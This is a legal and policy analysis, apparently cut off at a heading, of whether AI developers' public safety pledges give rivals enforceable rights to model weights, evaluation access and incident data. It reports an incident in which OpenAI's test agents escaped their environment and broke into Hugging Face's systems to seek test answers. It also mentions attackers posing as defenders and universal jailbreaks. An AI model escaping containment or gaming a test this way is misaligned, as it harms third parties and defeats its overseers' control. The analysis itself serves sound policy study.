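# Pledges and contracts for sharing safety resources between AI developers

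## The three resources and the kinds of promise that can cover them

Companies that build large AI models have publicly promised to cooperate on safety, and in some cases to help one another. These mutual-support pledges set no terms for any actual transfer. Contract law mostly determines whether a pledge gives one company an enforceable right against another, which a court or arbitrator will uphold with an order or damages. Competition law limits what rivals may share. A company might want to claim a model's weights, access to test a model, or data about an incident. An attack in July 2026 showed that such a need can arise suddenly.

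Over the weekend of July 11 to 13, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, and the models had escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

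Much of the press coverage focused on the defence. Fortune (2026) reported that the security team first tried a model from a leading American company, was blocked by its guardrails, and then turned to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). But CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported that several American models declined the task, and Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, citing CNBC, named Anthropic's Fable 5 among them.

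Hugging Face, the victim, confirmed the main points in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its team submitted the attacker's commands and code to "frontier models behind commercial APIs", which run on the provider's servers and are accessed over the internet. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a responder from an attacker, so the team ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines instead. Hugging Face did not name the providers or their country, so the claim that they were American rests on press reports. According to some headlines, GLM-5.2 also stopped the attack. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, did tell CNBC that the team used the model to contain it, but the disclosure mentions only that the model helped analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days.

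A defender in that position has no time to apply for access. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted security teams models with fewer blocks, but OpenAI reviews each request first and warns that "Approval is not automatic." It admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. Anthropic aims to answer applications for basic defensive work within a few days but may take a few weeks over applications to run simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, written by two Yale law students and published in Mint, describes a second case. OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, was under attack for 48 hours, and frontier models helped it until their filters blocked further help. It had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack, and the approval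 happened to arrive during it. The article proposes a public emergency line that would grant monitored access for about 72 hours. Providers have reason to be cautious, though. CNA reported that attackers in recent breaches got help from models by posing as defenders, and a provider that waived its checks for anyone claiming an emergency would also waive them for such attackers.

Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines. SANS, a security-training organisation, says more bluntly, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Defenders who rely on a local model give up some capability, since the best open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, according to a UK AI Security Institute finding that the Center for AI Safety relayed in August. A local model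 also doesn't meet Hugging Face's other need, which was to know who was attacking it.

OpenAI held that half of the evidence. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had left on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It replied that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. That exchange connected the two investigations, a week after the intrusion ended.

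Hugging Face is more a host than a rival to OpenAI. Two frontier developers would each have strong models of their own to read logs with, so they would probably care less about a lockout and more about seeing each other's logs or examining each other's models.

### What changes hands

Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up a working model. Transferring them means copying files. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. They fit on a single large disk, though running the model takes far more hardware than storing it. Whoever has the files can run the model without asking anyone, retrain it, or remove its refusals.

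A company that shares model weights cannot take them back. It can demand that the recipient delete them, but it cannot be sure that no copy survives. OpenAI's clean-up after the July attack suggests that finding every copy is hard even for a company searching its own systems. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had locked down the weights of the model family behind the attack, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version. A company that shares weights also risks losing the whole value of its training run, since the recipient can use the model to compete or study how it works. It also depends on the recipient's security, because a thief can steal whichever copy is less well guarded.

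Evaluation access is the permission and technical means to test a model without receiving its weights. The developer gives the tester an account or a key to a model that stays on the developer's servers, sometimes with documentation and sometimes with safeguards turned down. For example, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its hacking ability and its safeguards. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the UK institute found seven "universal attacks" (methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) during early access to OpenAI's Agent in 2025, and that OpenAI patched all seven before release.

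The developer can end evaluation access at any time by switching off the tester's key, which it can't do with weights it has shared, although the tester keeps what it has learned. The developer risks an unflattering finding, and a rival could save the model's answers and train its own model on them. If the safeguards are off, someone on the tester's side could also misuse the model.

How useful the access is depends on those safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, making five attempts at each under each access tier's settings. Help Net Security reports that without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the basic defensive tier, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under the tier for simulated attacks, they stopped none, and 34 of the 50 succeeded. The model was the same throughout,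 so a promise of "access to Opus 5.5" that omits the settings could mean any of these levels of access.

Defenders in such programmes get access through the same channel as evaluators, but they want to use the model rather than test it. A contract that permits one purpose does not automatically permit the other. In both cases the host can see what the defender or evaluator submits. Anthropic's programme normally requires data retention so that the company can watch for misuse. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself and counted it as a benefit that no attacker data or credentials left its systems.

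Incident data means the logs, findings and artefacts that show what happened in a safety or security failure. It ranges from a server name that one engineer tells another to a full activity log with the attacker's code attached. A developer cannot take this information back after sharing it, though some of it goes out of date, as a stolen password does once its owner replaces it.

The dangers for the giver are largely legal. Logs can contain live credentials, customers' information and working attack methods, and they can show that the giver was careless, as OpenAI's did. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI chose to publish this in its technical report, but a company with a more damaging record or more cautious lawyers might have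 withheld it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, liability or competitive harm.

### From public statement to statutory duty

Six kinds of instrument can cover a transfer of these resources. They are listed here from weakest to strongest, based on how definite an obligation each usually creates.

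| Instrument | Who owes what to whom |
|---|---|
| Public statement | The speaker usually owes no particular company anything. A regulator may act if the statement misleads. |
| Memorandum of understanding | Named parties record what they intend to do. Usually neither owes the other performance, though single clauses, often on confidentiality, may bind. |
| Voluntary sharing agreement | Each member decides whether to share. Those who receive something owe the giver the agreed limits on its use. |
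| Standing agreement | Each signatory owes the others the agreed response whenever a request meets the agreed conditions. |
| Single-transaction contract | One named company owes another a defined item. The recipient owes payment, secrecy or whatever else the two agreed. |
| Statutory duty | A company owes what the statute prescribes, usually to a public authority. |

A document's place in this order does not depend on its title, because a court looks at what the parties wrote and did. It does not depend on the size of the promise either. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI publicly committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to the people who defend essential services. That commitment is addressed to a class, so a water company within the class would struggle to show which part of the billion OpenAI owed it.

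In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding on access to new models with the US government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreement that Frontier Model Forum members signed in March 2025 is a voluntary sharing agreement. Some arrangements are harder to classify from outside. After the July attack, more than thirty companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-giganter inngår samarbeid etter historisk dataangrep* calls it an agreement on security cooperation, but the group's announced purpose is to build defensive tools that security teams can run themselves. A joint project of that kind need not oblige any member to share anything with another in an emergency.

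Even the access programmes for defenders depend on contracts. Organisations that apply to OpenAI's programme must accept a participant addendum and supply extra proof of identity and details of their intended use. The addendum appears in the Japanese version of the application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*. Applicants take on obligations before OpenAI has agreed to give them anything.

The table's order is misleading in two places for someone who needs help immediately. A single-transaction contract is more definite than a standing agreement because it doesn't depend on a later request, but two legal departments have to negotiate it first, whereas a standing agreement is already negotiated. A statutory duty is also the hardest of the six to escape, yet it tends to give a rival the least. The Frontier Model Forum describes mandatory incident reporting as generally running one way, from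 the company to the authority. California's frontier AI statute, for example, has developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A competitor with the same flaw in its own model has no claim to the report. Statutes can create duties between companies. European data-protection law requires a firm that processes data for a client to tell the client of a breach, but that client is already a contracting partner.

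### Permission, duty and right

Suppose researchers at company A find a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. It works on A's model and on the model of a rival, company B. The researchers write a report.

A has permission to share the report if no rule or promise forbids it. If A found the jailbreak in a customer's conversations, it may owe the customer confidentiality, and privacy law may cover the transcripts. If the report also describes A's unreleased products, competition law is relevant too. Permission alone doesn't oblige A to send the report. The White House framework of August 2026 gives a similar permission for evaluation access. Companies may submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials describe this as completely voluntary, but the government may in practice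 enforce it.

If A must send the report, it has a duty to share, and who can act on a breach depends on whom A owes that duty to. Suppose a statute requires A to report the jailbreak to a regulator. If A stays silent, the regulator can penalise it, but B ordinarily cannot, even though B's model has the same vulnerability. Or suppose A promised a third developer, C, that it would warn the whole industry. If A does nothing, C can complain, but B would first have to show that the promise was meant to give B a claim of its own.

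B has a right to receive the report only if A owes B a duty to send it. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished rights from permissions in 1913. One party's right is a duty that another party owes it, whereas a permission is only the absence of a duty to refrain. B would have a right to the report if the two companies had signed a standing agreement to send each other, within 24 hours, any jailbreak that works on the other's model. If A then failed to report one, B could take the matter to a court or an arbitrator.

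B can also have a right to a report that A lacks permission to share. If A signed that agreement and had also promised its customer secrecy, it cannot keep both promises, and B may end up with damages instead of the report. Whoever drafts the agreement therefore has to check A's other obligations before relying on its signature. A right to receive the report also does not determine how B may use it, so such agreements define covered use, the purposes for which a recipient may use what it gets. For example, B may be allowed to use the transcripts to patch its safeguards but not to train its next model.

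In July Hugging Face needed only permission to get its model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai had already published the files under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone run, change and redistribute the licensed material. Z.ai owed Hugging Face no further help, and Hugging Face didn't need any. OpenAI's logs, by contrast, were on OpenAI's servers, and Hugging Face could learn their contents only if OpenAI chose to tell it.

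## What AI developers have promised one another

OpenAI had made several public promises to cooperate on safety before its agents broke into Hugging Face. It offered in its 2018 Charter to help a competitor under certain conditions, and it signed commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. After the attack, it signed a White House Accord in September 2026 and a declaration in Paris in November. None of these five documents requires one developer to give another its model weights, access for evaluation or incident data. The companies made their firmest commitments about their own models and used weaker verbs for what they would do for each other.

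### The pledges of 2018 to 2024

OpenAI's Charter contains the most generous promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it was worried that the final stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions.

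OpenAI's pledge to start "assisting" another project is strongly worded, but it omits most of what a recipient would need. OpenAI named no beneficiary and did not say who judges whether a project's values are aligned. It gave only an example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so a project asking for help would first have to win agreement on its chances of success. "Assisting" could mean lending staff or computing power, sharing research, or handing over model weights. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so a project that wanted specific help would need a second signed agreement with OpenAI.

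The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, the year the company restructured. OpenAI wrote it alone and can change or withdraw it without anyone else's agreement, so anyone citing the clause should check the live page and keep a dated copy. There is no public record of OpenAI assisting a project under the clause.

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

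One of the eight commitments is, according to its heading, to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The only firm undertaking in the body of the clause is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared standards, and that forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information. A company could therefore arguably keep the commitment by joining a forum without sharing any information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum within a week of making the commitments.

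The White House's press summary described a firmer commitment than the document did. According to the summary, the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry", so someone who read only the summary would think they had promised to share the information itself.

In their 2023 commitments, the companies promised to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights from outside attackers and their own staff, and to limit access to people whose jobs require it. Sharing unreleased weights with a rival would require an exception to this promise.

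In their Associated Press report on the announcement, O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments gave no detail on who would hold the companies accountable. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep to the commitments under the incoming Trump administration (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some, including Inflection AI, explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

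In October 2023 the G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It asks them to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia, and it lists evaluation reports among the things to share. But governments, not developers, wrote the code, and they qualified the sharing with "as appropriate", which lets the company that holds the information decide whether to share it.

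In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The first 16 included Zhipu AI, which developed the model that Hugging Face used in July 2026. The strongest commitments again concern each company's own conduct. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

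The companies repeated the 2023 phrase "work toward information sharing" but left out the forum. They added that they "should" share, "as appropriate", details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, when those details are too sensitive to publish. A rival might count as a trusted actor, but the company holding the details decides whether it does.

The companies later reported sharing mostly with governments and outside experts. Before the February 2025 summit in Paris, OpenAI listed steps it had taken on its voluntary commitments. They included a network of outside testers and agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes, which had evaluated its o1 models. MLex quoted a critic, Soder, who complained that even on sharing with governments there was a lot of language such as "we may decide". The governments at the summit did not push for more. In their closing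 statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they only "note" the voluntary commitments from Seoul and the earlier Bletchley Park summit.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and that the Accord is not legally enforceable.

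The body of the Accord fits on one page, and most of its wording appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company undertakes to set up four "layers of controls and audits", and it can set up all four without speaking to another signatory:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities of its models and their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are meant to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
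2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on what they find.

If one company's auditor discovers that AI agents can get out of a widely used type of test environment, the auditor reports to the board committee, which has to make sure that the company fixes the flaw. The Accord does not require anyone to warn a rival that uses the same type of environment. It also gives no signatory a right to inspect another's controls or read another's audit. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." His statement that AI firms should police themselves,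 reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), fits the text better.

Even if two signatories agreed to swap audits, the results might not be comparable. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

The companies make one cooperative promise, to meet regularly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the purpose of these meetings, which is to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". The companies could use the meetings to agree on how to isolate a test environment or what an incident report should contain. They could even draft a sharing agreement, although nothing obliges them to.

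The promise leaves out most of what would make such meetings dependable. It does not set how often the companies meet or who convenes them, nor does it require a company to adopt a standard it helped write. A company can attend without bringing any logs or test results. It also doesn't cover requests for help between meetings, when the victim of an attack would be most likely to make one. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, which gives the companies' lawyers another reason to keep the agenda general.

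Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The signatories said that they were committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law required them, and that it might make sense "over time" to put the measures into law. The Accord provides no penalty for a company that falls behind.

The Accord originally had no deadlines either. The administration's AI task force and the companies set some on December 3, and CNA reported the main points of the White House statement that followed. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

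The companies are to introduce internal controls, which are supposed to stop models from breaking into other people's systems, in two stages. The first deadline, at the end of December, is for announcing a plan, which the statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) calls "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls". The companies also "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31. That wording could mean one minimum standard shared by all six companies or a separate one that each company sets for itself.

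None of the milestones in these reports sets a date for the companies' meetings with each other. The December terms come from a White House account of a meeting, not from a text that the companies signed, so a company could dispute how the account describes its position. Anyone who wants to hold a signatory to its promise would first need to establish which legal entity made it, and that may not be obvious. Musk signed the Accord for xAI, but CNA lists SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting.

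### The Paris Call

President Macron of France convened about 50 participants in Paris and online on November 9, and the meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed, according to the Canadian prime minister's office list in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The leaders of six countries and four civil-society organisations also signed. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

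Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both the Accord and the Paris Call. Of the two, Google signed only the Accord and Microsoft only the Call. The Call remains open to new signatories, and press accounts of who has joined already differ. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers, though Japan is not on the Canadian list. The official list is a safer source than any report of it.

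ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Developers of advanced models promise to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the systems, to build in ways to interrupt them, and to strengthen internal oversight.

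The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and to collect them in a public repository. Rivals could read these results, and the standard formats would make it easier to compare models. But a working method for defeating a safeguard is highly sensitive, so the signatories would presumably leave it out of the repository, even though a rival whose model has the same weakness would need it.

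The promise on incidents comes closest to what Hugging Face lacked in July. The signatories committed to strengthen mechanisms for early warning and for reporting serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control over AI systems. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. In a statement reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron described the aim as better sharing of alerts after a serious incident. BetaKit quotes another aim from the text, "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats", which is the closest the Call comes to mutual support.

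A promise to share alerts is much narrower than a promise to share incident data. Hugging Face could have learned from an alert in July that the agents were OpenAI's. Sharing the logs of what those agents did would have been a separate disclosure, and a riskier one for OpenAI. A company can also strengthen a warning mechanism without sending its warnings to other developers, and the promise, as ABC Color describes it, does not specifically name other developers as recipients.

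OpenAI and Hugging Face have both signed the Call. If a similar attack happened now, Hugging Face could remind OpenAI that it had promised to improve warnings, and OpenAI might respond to protect its reputation. Hugging Face would have little else to rely on. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no system of sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he did not object to the statement's content, but that without regulators to follow it up, "it will never work".

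### The promises by clause and by resource

The table lists each clause that bears on cooperation, with the Accord's separate duties for comparison. "None" under remedy means that the text provides no remedy. Whether a court would still enforce the wording depends on contract law.

| Text and clause | Promisor | Beneficiary | Verb | Resource | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter (2018), assistance | OpenAI | An unnamed "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | "commit to" | Unspecified assistance | The project nears AGI before OpenAI does | None |
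| White House commitments (2023), information sharing | 16 companies | Companies and governments in general | "work toward"; "commit to establish or join" a forum | Information on risks, capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards | None | None |
| Hiroshima code (2023), information sharing | No signatories; the G7 addressed it to developers | Other developers, governments, civil society, academia | "work towards" | Evaluation reports; information on incidents and risks | None | None |
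| Seoul commitments (2024), information sharing | 16 companies, later 20 | Unnamed; "trusted actors" for sensitive details | "work toward"; "should" | Unspecified information | None | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026), four layers | Each of six companies separately | Customers and the public | "committed to" | Internal controls and audits | Training and deployment of frontier models | None |
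| White House Accord, meetings | The six companies together | Unnamed | "will" | Standards and best practices | None; "regularly" | None |
| December milestones (2026) | The same six, in the White House's account | Unnamed | "agreed"; "committed"; "will aim to" | Internal team, auditor, roadmap, minimum standards, board review | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None reported |
| Paris Call (November 2026), evaluation | Ten companies, with governments and others | Independent experts and the public | "commit to" facilitate and publish | Evaluation by experts; non-sensitive results | None reported | None reported |
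| Paris Call, incident alerts | The same signatories | Unnamed | "commit to" strengthen; "will study" | Early warnings and incident reports | A serious incident | None reported |

No clause in the table explicitly requires one developer to give another its model weights. The word "assisting" in OpenAI's Charter could cover weights, but only if OpenAI agreed to that in the later document the clause calls for. In Seoul the companies repeated their 2023 promise to protect unreleased weights, so a signatory could cite either promise as a defensible reason to refuse to share them.

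Developers have promised evaluation access in several clauses, but never to a rival. Under the Accord, access goes to an external auditor or evaluator that the company picks, and under the Paris Call, it goes to qualified independent experts. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed outside evaluators. A competitor's safety team may be well qualified, but it would be hard to consider independent. It might learn something from published findings, but it could not run its own tests.

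The texts come closest to a promise between developers on incident data. In the 2023 commitments, the companies said they would work toward sharing information on attempts to circumvent safeguards. The Hiroshima code also covers incident reporting, and the Paris signatories have added warnings. None of these texts specifies a log, a deadline or a recipient, so a company could satisfy the wording with a two-line notice that something had happened. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but its signatories report to the authorities, not to competitors.

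The table does not cover the August 2026 open letter on cyber defence. A company that wants to rely on the letter should ask the same questions about its wording, starting with who signed it and whether any signatory promised to give something to another.

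## How to test whether a pledge gives another company a right

Suppose a developer asks OpenAI for assistance under its Charter, or complains that the companies behind the White House Accord never hold their meetings. A court would ask four questions, in order, to decide whether the developer has an enforceable right. Did the other company make a promise? Did it intend to be bound? Are the terms certain enough to enforce? Did it get something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration? A "no" to any of these usually defeats a contract claim, though a few other doctrines can sometimes allow the claim to succeed.

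American courts often take these rules from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of case law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement isn't legislation, and each state has its own contract law. The laws most likely to apply are those of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and Delaware, where both are incorporated. OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify a governing law, so the two sides might first have to argue about which law applies.

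### Did the company make a promise?

Section 2 of the Restatement defines a promise as a commitment to act or refrain from acting in a specified way, expressed so that the other side is justified in taking it as one. A company that only describes its current plans or beliefs has not made a promise.

The English case of *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* depended on this difference. In the mid-1980s the bank Kleinwort Benson agreed to lend up to £10 million to a tin-trading subsidiary of Malaysia Mining Corporation. The parent company refused to guarantee the loan but signed a "comfort letter", in which it wrote that "it is our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary could meet its debts. The bank accepted the letter and charged a slightly higher rate. In 1985 the tin market collapsed, the subsidiary failed, and the parent would not pay. A trial judge found for the bank, but the Court of Appeal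 reversed the decision in 1989 because the parent had truthfully described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it.

AI companies often call something a commitment without specifying anything that a court could check they had done. For example, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, once wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity".

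The Charter's assistance clause does better, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a qualifying project and to assist it. The Accord's cooperative clause also covers future conduct, since it says the companies "will" meet regularly. Their stronger statement that they "are committed to doing this", quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, covers only the controls and audits.

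Neither promise names a company that could claim under it, but a promise to the whole world can still be legally binding. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the seller of a smoke ball, a supposed flu remedy, had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used the ball as directed and still caught influenza. The advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Mrs Carlill used the ball, fell ill and won her £100. The advertisement specified exactly what she had to do and what she would get. No AI developer has yet specified both in a pledge to its rivals.

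### Did it intend to be bound?

In American law, under section 21 of the Restatement, a company can make a contract without thinking about legal consequences, but there may be no contract if it showed that it didn't intend its promise to have any. English courts, by contrast, require an intention to create legal relations, but they presume it between businesses, and the party denying it has to prove otherwise. The presumption didn't help Kleinwort Benson, because an intention to be bound doesn't make a description of policy a promise.

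In both systems the judge asks how the words and the setting would strike a reasonable reader. An executive's private reservations don't count.

The setting of the Accord suggests that it isn't a contract. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, and that Trump likened it to a constitution. Johnson didn't sign the document, so his description is weak evidence of what the companies meant, and the signatories' own remarks matter more. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying on the day that how to address the risks "is still under discussion". The companies also wrote that lawmakers might codify the steps later, which suggests that they didn't think of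 the steps as law yet, although a contract can bind without a statute.

Some evidence suggests that the companies intended to be legally bound. The document's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and The Western Journal reproduces a post in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the heads of the labs "have committed to implementing robust internal controls". The passages quoted in the press also don't include a sentence disclaiming legal effect, which would have settled the matter. But Zuckerberg was writing about the controls. On the meetings, a court would probably conclude that the six companies had announced a plan to cooperate and left the legal commitments for later.

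The Charter is a closer case. OpenAI published it as a set of principles, which suggests aspiration, but it used the word "commit" and attached no disclaimer. The strongest point against a claimant is that OpenAI left the specifics to later agreements, so a reasonable reader would expect it to become legally bound only when it signed one.

### Are the terms certain enough?

Under section 33 of the Restatement, terms are reasonably certain if a court can use them to tell whether someone broke the promise and to choose an appropriate remedy. Under the same section, open terms can also suggest that the company wasn't making an offer, which may be a second reason for a claim based on a vague pledge to fail.

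Suppose a project shows that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI accepts that the project is value-aligned and safety-conscious. If OpenAI then did nothing, a court might well find a breach, because doing nothing isn't assisting on any reading. The court would have much more trouble choosing a remedy, because OpenAI could assist in very different ways and nothing in the clause indicates which one it owes. Courts fill small gaps, such as a missing delivery date, but they don't usually fill in what was promised.

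"Stop competing" is too vague as well. It might require OpenAI to halt its largest training run or to stop selling ChatGPT. A promise between rivals to stop competing would also need a check under competition law.

A claimant would have a stronger case if OpenAI had already started to help, because under section 34 of the Restatement, the parties' conduct can make an uncertain term definite. If OpenAI had given a project three months' access to an unreleased model for safety tests, the project could argue that "assisting" had come to mean at least providing such access. But there is no known conduct of that kind.

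The Accord's promise to meet is easier to apply because it requires so little. The six companies would break it if they held no meeting for two years. But a company would struggle to show what it had lost because no meeting took place, and damages depend on loss. Even a judge willing to order the meeting could not order anyone to bring logs, since no company promised to bring them.

English courts reach similar results in a slightly different way. They try hard to uphold a commercial deal that the parties have begun to perform, but they don't enforce an agreement to agree on an essential term later.

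### Did it get anything in exchange?

Under section 71 of the Restatement, consideration must be part of a bargain. The company making the promise must seek some act or return promise in exchange, and the other side must give it in exchange for the promise.

The American scholar Samuel Williston explained the test with a story about a rich man who tells a tramp that he can buy an overcoat on the rich man's credit if he walks round the corner to the clothing shop. The rich man is offering a gift, and the walk is a condition of receiving it, not something he wants in exchange for the coat.

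The Charter looks like the overcoat example. A project must come close to building AGI before OpenAI owes it any help, but OpenAI isn't offering the help in exchange for coming close. A claimant could reply that OpenAI offered it to encourage other developers to take safety seriously. The reply has some force, because the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company also wanted strangers to behave in a certain way. But that company profited when people bought and used its product. OpenAI asked nobody to adopt a particular safety practice in return for its help, and most developers would say they had their own reasons to be careful.

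The Accord does better on consideration than on the other requirements for a contract. Six companies each promised to meet, and one company's promise can be consideration for another's. A developer that agrees to work on common standards plausibly wants its competitors to do the same, since otherwise it alone would bear the cost. But the companies wrote that they would implement the controls "regardless of whether this is required", which sounds like six separate declarations rather than an exchange of promises. That phrase covers the controls and not the meetings, so the promises to meet could still be consideration for one another. Showing this would not help much while intention to create legal relations and certainty of terms are in doubt.

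English courts define consideration a little more broadly, as a benefit to the party making the promise or a burden that the other party takes on at the promising party's request. English law also binds a company that makes its promise in a deed, a document signed and delivered with certain formalities, even if the company gets nothing in return. None of the pledges is a deed, and most American states, including California, no longer enforce a promise made without consideration just because it is in a sealed document.

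Even if the Charter clause were an offer, OpenAI could withdraw it before anyone accepted. Under section 46 of the Restatement, a company that makes an offer to the general public can end it with a notice that gets equal publicity. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles no longer included the promise to step aside and assist another project. But OpenAI didn't replace the Charter, which was still on its website in June with the clause intact. A claimant could argue that OpenAI hadn't withdrawn the offer because it was still publishing it. OpenAI could answer that a rival developer would have seen the newspaper coverage of the change.

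Neither promise is likely to be a contract. The Charter clause is clearly a promise, but it lacks certainty and probably consideration. The Accord's cooperative clause may have consideration, but it probably lacks the intention to be legally bound, and a company that sued successfully would get only a meeting.

### Could a rival claim that it relied on the promise?

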